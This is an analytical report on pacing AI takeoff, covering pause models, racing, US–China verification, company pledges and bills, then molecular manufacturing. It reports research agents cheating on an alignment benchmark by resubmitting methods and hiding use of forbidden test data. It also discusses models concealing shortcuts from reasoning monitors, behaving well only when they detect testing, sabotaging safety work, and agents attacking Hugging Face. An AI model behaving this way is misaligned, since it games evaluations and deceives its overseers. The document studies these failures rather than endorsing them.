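Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's figures for the length and danger of takeoff come from a set of proposals that staff at the AI Futures Project spent most of a week writing. The staff gave the figures "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

The productivity figure is inferred from the same example. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats this regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with 5 percent of computing power going to safety, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to achieve that reduction. After 12 months, 36 percent of the original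 cumulative hazard of 1.39 remains, which is 0.49. Waiting adds about 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

The scenario therefore assumes how much regulation would reduce the risk, which is what people most want to know. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that regulation would cut the risk only to 60 percent, the same method would give a productivity less than half as high, and no policy could meet both Gan's ceiling and deadline. The 8 percent figure follows from a guess, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast.

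Some of the results hold when the other inputs change. Gan reran the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the productivity needed to keep both promises stayed the same because the ceiling fell in proportion. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the research productivity needed for the learn-first policy is slightly lower, but customers lose 43 percent of five years' value because they get nothing for the first four years.

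### Does safety research need the final system?

Amodei says researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023 but can do a great deal with it now. If he is right, a month of safety research achieves much more than it did three years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as an estimate a regulator could rely on.

Others think the most useful work will become possible only later. In *The Checklist*, a researcher at an AI company writes that the company's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it is often hard to tell whether findings from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones.

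Suppose a company in Gan's model pauses development for 12 months and moves the computing power it saves to safety research. If the research is equally productive throughout takeoff and its results stay useful, it is best to pause immediately, which cuts the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. If instead research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, it is best to wait about nine months. But waiting helps only slightly, lowering the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

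The claim that safety work needs advanced systems therefore changes little in this scenario if the claim is moderate. It matters much more if only the final system can teach researchers anything useful, because they would have to do their work while the most dangerous system existed. At the end of Gan's full-speed path, just operating that system carries a hazard of 0.6 a month, which means about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month unless the research lowers the hazard very quickly.

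Bostrom's plan to hurry to AGI and then pause avoids this difficulty because he models all the danger as occurring at launch. Anyone who wants to leave the safety work until the final system exists first needs a reliable way to contain it, and researchers would have to develop containment methods on weaker systems. So even then, at least some of the safety work has to come early.

The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AI can help with alignment and government. Gan's main scenario supports nearly the opposite approach. Whether late research is worth waiting for depends on how much more productive it is, and the threefold increase in Gan's example may be far too small if AI takes over most of the research.

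### What happens if safety research achieves little

The AI Futures Project lists four ways to pace development, which governments could adopt roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause, with all computing power used to serve customers. Governments could next require minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, or let companies use only older models to do AI research. The most ambitious option is a limit on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors.

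Gan calculated what such rules would do if safety research achieved nothing at all:

| Rule | The AI Futures Project's example | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | Falls by 4.7 percentage points if the pause lasts 12 months and comes at the start |
| Minimum shares | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research | Rises by 5.4 points |
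| Older models only | Models at least 9 months old | Rises by 16.8 points, with a lag of 21 months |
| Limit on risk | Less than 1 percent a month for each company | No company can finish takeoff within a limit this low |

Minimum shares raise the risk because the company spends longer at every level of capability without learning anything useful. The rule about older models does more harm because it slows the last and most dangerous part of takeoff the most. (Gan uses a lag of 21 months instead of 9 so that this rule causes the same delay as the others.) The pause is an exception because chips accumulate while the company waits, so it then moves through the dangerous levels faster.

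The apparently strong argument these results provide against slowing down when alignment is very hard relies on a doubtful assumption. The main version of the model counts no danger after takeoff. Gan justifies this by arguing that AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. But if years of safety research had achieved nothing, it would be strange to expect the most powerful system to become harmless as soon as it was finished. If danger continues after takeoff, a late delay can be worthwhile, provided the research does achieve something.

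If a rule fixes shares of computing power, a regulator knows when each milestone will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. If the rule limits risk instead, the regulator doesn't know how long the delay will be. Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter, and few governments that worry about a rival would wait that long.

More time does not guarantee more safety research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the project 20 percent of its computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project wants a minimum share of resources reserved for safety research, but it admits that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because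 most work mixes the two.

One proposal would require companies to publish what they do with the computing power reserved for safety. A company that secretly used it to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the results with all its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the systems people worry about.

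### The overhang objection

Critics of pauses warn about an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, and calls the unused chips "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. Its own proposed agreement includes mutually assured destruction of computing power.

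Gan's figures show that the effect could be large. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start of takeoff, then goes back to using half its computing power for development. By then it has four times as many chips, so takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18. The year-long pause therefore delays the final system by only five months.

In the model, this catching up is harmless or even helpful because each step carries the same risk however quickly the company takes it. People who fear speed reject that assumption because they think a developer who rushes from one system to the next has less chance to notice that something is wrong. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

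Growth in computing power can also help safety. In the learn-first policy, the company has the same extra chips but uses only an eighth of its total for development, so it goes no faster than it would have a year earlier. The overhang is therefore a good objection to a pause that ends without any limits, but a weaker one to delay in general. Somebody does have to keep a company from using most of its chips for whatever would earn it the most money.

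An overhang of methods would be harder to prevent, because limits on chips would not stop researchers from having ideas. Gan's model leaves this overhang out, since progress in the model comes only from computing power that the company devotes to development. But the AI Futures Project expects that during a full pause people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might produce training data for later use.

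### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI can do safety research, that research should become more productive as AI improves, and even a fast takeoff might leave time for a lot of it. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

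Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it on a single chip, got a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. A method scored well only if it improved the model's results on all of the three to five tests for that fault. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

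The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for reducing seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after a little over six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

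Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was unfair. The agents could test a method and improve it, while the human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so some of their advantage was luck. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score or by hiding their use of forbidden test data. They excluded those runs but cannot know how many others their monitoring missed.

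Even so, the study is good evidence that AI can already greatly speed up one kind of safety research. The results on larger models also bear on one of Gan's unknowns, whether safety knowledge remains useful as AI grows more capable. But a model several times as large is still far from superintelligence, and nobody knows how much making a small model lie less often on a test reduces the chance that people lose control of AI.

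Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already know how to measure. Much of the research that matters most has no such tests, so researchers have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make this judgment. They collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences, and asked models to pick the better one in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would agree 77 percent of the time.

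With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human results are perhaps more worrying. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time. Discussion raised this to 68 percent for the judgments they felt sure of, and Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent only by keeping pairs with a wide gap in scores. The low agreement supports MIRI's complaint that few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, though it could also mean that many of the proposals, which a model had written, were about equally good. Still, if experts often disagree about which research is worth doing, a few extra years may produce a lot of research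 without improving safety much.

### How would anyone know that AI had become safer?

Safety research can fail without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways that automating this research could go wrong. A misaligned AI might sabotage the work. People and AI might look for a solution and fail to find one, but they would then know that they had to stop. Or the research might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI had spotted, so that developers went ahead, wrongly believing the next system was safe. This last failure could happen even if every AI involved was sincerely trying to do the research well.

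In Gan's scenario, each time the company wrongly believed it had halved the hazard, the true hazard would double relative to its estimate. If two of the halvings behind the 8 percent figure were mistaken throughout takeoff, the real risk would be about 28 percent, but the company would see no reason to slow down.

Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could learn to mention shortcuts less often while taking as many as before, which would make its reasoning a worse guide to what it was doing. If the mentions became half as common, the developers might wrongly conclude that they had halved the problem.

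That would matter because developers typically have one AI monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Tests of a model's behaviour are less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave well only for the test. If it also treats ordinary work as a possible test, the results would still be a fair sample of how it acts. But good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model treats the situation as a possible test than when it does not.

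These problems make the AI Futures Project's limit on risk especially hard to enforce, since assessors would have to turn this evidence into a monthly probability. The group notes that METR's risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimates of risk, and expects companies to press assessors for favourable results. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Regulators can apply that standard because engineers can test parts until they break and investigators can study past crashes. Nobody can use these methods to estimate the chance of losing control of AI, because it has never happened and people might not be able to recover from it.

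## Can anyone slow down without making things worse?

A company can believe that its technology might kill everyone and still have reason to build it quickly. If it slows down alone, a less careful rival may build it first, and the company will have given up its influence for very little benefit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the leading companies' position in the summer of 2026 this way.

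### Why a careful developer may still race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level, which depends on luck, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works, and an AI that doesn't work causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its enmity. At an enmity of 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

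Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, nobody knows how skilled either team is, and skill varies over the same range as safety. If both teams take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and there is no danger. But if one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, and winning is worth nearly 1. The added 1 percent risk of disaster offsets only half of that gain, because it makes the team worse off only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. So the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same. They stop when both have a safety level of 0.5, because a win is then worth only half as much and the gain from lowering safety further no longer exceeds the loss.

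The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team still has the same even chance of winning as before. In general, when nobody knows anyone's skill, the teams settle at a safety level of

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and skill varies between 0 and µ. These are the chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
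|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is unskilled has to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. This is a weak argument against letting outsiders inspect AI companies, because real companies already know a good deal about their own abilities. The second and third columns are therefore the more relevant comparison. They show that openness does no harm and sometimes helps, unless skill matters more than precautions, in which case openness can be slightly worse. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

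The heads of American AI companies probably don't think a competitor's safe success would be as bad as extinction, so the figures for an enmity of 1 are too pessimistic for them. Those figures may fit rival governments better.

### The prize for arriving first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams compete by skimping on safety. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), companies instead compete by speeding up, while safety research stays at 5 percent of computing power. Three companies go through the 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project's example, which carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but a company that arrives early has a better chance of leading the market afterwards.

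If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, the best pace for them would stretch takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6 percent. This calculation counts only the companies' own stakes. So even selfish companies could want a government to slow them all down, which may help explain why their executives have asked for it.

Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Under a rule common to all companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. A racing company requires 8.3 points, with 0.5 added because it bears only a third of the danger it creates and 7.5 added because delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

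If a single company slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals slow down only a little, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction a rule for everyone would achieve. It is still a very large reduction, but by the model's formula the company's chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1 percent.

More competitors make the race faster and riskier. Two companies would take 28 months at a risk of 53 percent, while four would take less than 15 months at a risk of 81 percent. A rule that raised safety research to 25 percent of computing power but didn't limit speed would lower the risk only to 54 percent, because the companies would divert their remaining chips from customers and race even faster.

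Complete openness would slow the companies as much as a rule that applied to all of them would. If every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead by making them. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The model doesn't prove that the prize drives the companies, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed the example assumes. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains less than half of the difference between racing and a common rule. The model also leaves out the money that companies earn from customers during the race.

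### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

A shared rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and at the 69-month pace a foreign rival would overtake the American companies after about 14 months. Even some who want to slow down take this risk seriously. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world".

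*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the model, which starts six months behind the leader and whose safety research is half as productive. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. Some domestic safety rules increase that chance. One ceiling on risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global chance to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, so the follower catches up just when the systems are most dangerous.

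Restraint at the beginning works much better. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, but if the leader stops, the follower has fewer of them left to use as it catches up. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the global risk falls from 80 to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent expected if both countries paused.

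That is a good reply to the claim that a leading country has no room for caution, but it assumes that the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other. If it can't, even a two-year pause by both countries would leave a risk of 79 percent instead of 7, because the follower would still complete its own, more dangerous takeoff. Gan also infers the 81 percent from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it directly.

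A country can lengthen its lead without anyone's agreement by making its discoveries harder to copy. If those discoveries spread half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months and lower the risk to 18 percent. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

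Limits on chip exports also gain time, but they make cooperation harder. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that an obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

Another reply is that a shared danger gives rivals a common interest. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance, and 0.6 if its rival does. Gan assumes that a secret advance carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and that control over AI is worth four times as much as everything else a country gains by surviving. A government that put the risk above 34 percent would do better to keep the agreement as long as its rival did. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so it would need reassurance. An agreement is therefore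 easier to reach if governments believe the warnings.

### What an agreement would have to verify

In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as an example, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Research is also open to view.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that verifying a pause is much harder than nuclear inspection. Missile silos are easy to find, but developers can train AI secretly in private data centres, and better algorithms leave few outward signs. The paper adds that American companies are putting their models on classified military networks, where inspectors would be unwelcome. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether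 its chips are running models for customers or training a more powerful one, so inspectors would need to see what happens inside.

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country that cheats undetected gets a payoff of 3.2, while one that is caught in time gets 1, the payoff from an open race. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff for complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either country stands to gain from the agreement.

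Detection must also come early enough for the other country to respond, and this gets harder as a pause continues. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while models don't advance. On that assumption, a trailing country that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it complies for a year first, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although its visible lag hasn't changed. If it starts cheating after a year and inspectors find out ten months later, it is already ahead.

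Shorter warning times require more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example that happens after 18.9 months. Other assumptions give quite different dates:

| Change to the main example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 months |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 months |
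| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control, so these dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that falling behind for a while is a serious loss in itself. In his main scenario, a follower cheats and overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still finishes takeoff first.

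The general point is more convincing than the dates. Monitoring that is good enough at the start of a pause may be too slow two years later, and Plan A's pause lasts five years. The obvious remedy is to limit new chips as well as new models, since the follower needs less time to catch up only because its computing power grows. That would also prevent much of the overhang that critics of pauses fear, but the countries would have to give up chips they could have used to serve customers.

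Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. If an immediate race carried an 80 percent risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The rival would know this, so the threat to resume racing would not deter it. In the model, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

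### The 2023 letter and the companies' promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people have signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Amodei didn't sign. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

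Anthropic's own policy committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In June it asked for the option of a verifiable pause that leading companies in several countries would observe together, and said that a pause by one company would accomplish much less. Gan's model supports that claim. But a promise to pause alone is tested only when rivals keep going, so Anthropic gave up its promise just as it was about to be tested.

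The June proposal got a cool reception. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic was seeking government intervention to protect its position, according to Fudan University. The company had filed confidentially to go public three days before, and it released two new models five days afterwards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

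A pause preserves the lead of whoever is ahead, so it is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive. That motive explains the employees' statement in July less well, because its signatories came from companies in different positions. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Altman had changed his tone. Axios reports that he told journalists that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped word the statement. He also said the attack had forced the company to pause its own training. A company can evidently stop for a while when its leaders are frightened enough, though a short pause after an accident harms it much less than falling behind for years.

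Nolan reports that experts think companies want neutral, government-backed rules. A government could check that a slowdown was real and hold every company to it.

### Washington and Beijing

Altman and Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but President Trump did not. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation without giving details. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and said winning would help to deal with the risks.

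Beijing objected to a different part of the essay, Amodei's demand for continued restrictions on chip sales. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither response rules out a joint slowdown, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. But Amodei was asking China to cooperate while accepting second place, and Beijing had little reason to do both.

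Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The meeting left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The incident channel could help if a swarm of agents escaped, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

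Five days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also doesn't address the speed of AI development, so Gan expects it not to change the race. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more for safety.

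### The statement against Anthropic and the bills in Congress

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

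The models predict that even a company that sincerely wants a rule against racing will race while asking for one, so doing both is not necessarily hypocritical. The laws a company supports are a better test of its sincerity, and Anthropic's record on them is mixed. Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. But in October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill already there. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

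In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress in September as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Members have since put forward three substantial proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

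Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies to check compliance. This is close to the common rule in Gan's model, though it would bind only developers that American law can reach. By 4 December the Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and Congress had passed none of the three. Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, as long as the whole takeoff lasts in the AI Futures Project's example.

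## Can molecular manufacturing be built, and would AI bring it sooner?

Fears about nanotechnology, from gray goo to a sudden arms race, depend on people being able to make machines that build things by placing molecules precisely. Ribosomes do something similar when they assemble proteins in cells, but they work in water and use only a small set of parts. Between 2001 and 2003, two prominent scientists argued publicly over whether engineers could build a dry, mechanical and much more versatile version. Some of the best evidence has come only since December 2025.

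### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, began the debate with *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001). He said Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive, and gave two reasons. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms nearby, so a robot would need a separate arm to control each one. The arms would be made of atoms too, and that many arms wouldn't fit in a space about a nanometre wide. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would cling to the arm that carried it, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right place.

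Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he explained that an assembler would hold a reactive molecule and move it to a chosen spot. The molecule's other atoms would need no fingers because they would stay bonded to their neighbours. Freitas and Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool holds the other. They also point out that ribosomes have neither problem.

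Smalley then changed his argument. He accepted that ribosomes and enzymes do precise chemistry, but argued that they need water and that nothing that works in water can make a silicon crystal or steel. If a dry robot arm pushed two molecules together, he said, they would react, but usually not in the way its designers wanted. Drexler answered that engineers who got the wrong product could change the molecules, their position or their surroundings, or make something else. Smalley thought the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

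Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled the matter. Smalley had retreated from "never" to a short list, but he didn't show why the list had to be short. Drexler relied mainly on calculations and could not point to a laboratory that had built anything complicated by his method. The ribosome is weaker evidence than Freitas and Merkle suggest. In *NanoDebate* (2005), the physicist Richard Jones argued that biology shows some radical form of nanotechnology to be possible, but not necessarily Drexler's, because the machines in cells are not really mechanical.

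According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many British experts at a workshop sided with Smalley and thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some worried more about whether nanotubes and other tiny particles could damage people's health. The full report, which the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published in 2004, likewise concentrated on materials that companies were already making and discussed self-replicating machines in an annex.

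### Placing carbon atoms two at a time

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has since done some of the chemistry that Smalley doubted. Its papers have many authors, including Freitas and Merkle.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the electric current that crosses the gap between them. The current depends so strongly on distance that the microscope can map single atoms. It can also move them, but researchers seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the needle, so they can't reliably predict how the needle will react.

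Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this problem by swapping the roles of probe and surface. Their probe is a silicon chip that ends in a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. Tall molecules of known structure stand on the opposite surface, and each acts as a needle that maps the terrace. The same molecules also serve as tools. Each has three legs that attach it to the surface, a rigid cage, and a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine.

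Placing a carbon pair on the chip takes five steps:

1. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
2. They raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off the molecule, which makes the carbon pair highly reactive.
3. They line up the molecule with the prepared site, switch off the voltage and bring the two together. Each approach goes 50 trillionths of a metre deeper than the last, and they take an image after each one.
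4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When the chip pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks and the carbon stays on the chip.
5. They move the chip over a fresh molecule, which they use to check the result and add the next pair.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, did this at 4 K (−269 °C). They arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the chip, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried placing carbon on bare silicon without preparing the site. They also redesigned the tool to pull silicon atoms out of the chip.

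| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the two pairs into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
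| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

These results count heavily against Smalley's two original objections. A single tool was enough to control the reaction, and it nearly always released its carbon in the right place. It needed neither water nor anything like an enzyme. Smalley's later complaint was accurate for bare silicon, where the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon. But preparing the site, the kind of change in conditions Drexler had in mind, raised the success rate to 93 percent.

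Smalley could still be right that few reactions are reliable. The reactions in the table involve only hydrogen, carbon and silicon, on one kind of surface. Among the prepared sites, the success rate was lowest at the most crowded one, where a finished chain stood next to the target. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the new carbon sometimes bonded to that chain. With only 32 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 68 to 93 percent, but crowding could become a serious problem in larger structures.

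Even the perfect score in the last row is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent. CBN has filed patents on the work and treats the data as its intellectual property, though academics may ask to see it.

### How far this is from a factory

At a success rate of 184 in 197, the chance of completing 100 steps in a row is 0.934^100, or about one in a thousand. Drexler's replicator of nearly 150 million atoms would take about 75 million steps at two atoms per step. The tools now fail about once in 15 steps, and they could fail only once in about 108 million to have an even chance of finishing the replicator without a mistake.

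Tools don't have to be that reliable if people can correct mistakes. If researchers could detect and undo every failure, 100 successful steps would take only about 107 attempts, plus the repairs. CBN's researchers already look at the site after each attempt, so they usually know when something has gone wrong. Undoing the mistake is harder. Blue and colleagues describe one case in which removing a silicon atom knocked another loose, and they picked up the stray atom with the next tool. They call this a preliminary form of error correction. A carbon pair in the wrong place would need a different fix.

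Speed is another problem. At one minute per step, which is probably optimistic because the researchers take so many images, 75 million steps would take 143 years. A thousand microscopes could do the work in 52 days, but only if somebody found a way to join the pieces. Drexler had imagined a single machine placing a million atoms a second.

A self-copying machine would also need much that CBN hasn't tried to build. Each of the company's molecules can deliver only one carbon pair, and chemists have to make the replacements. A factory would have to reload its own tools. A free-living replicator would also have to find its own energy and raw materials, and do all this in warm, wet and dirty surroundings instead of a very cold vacuum.

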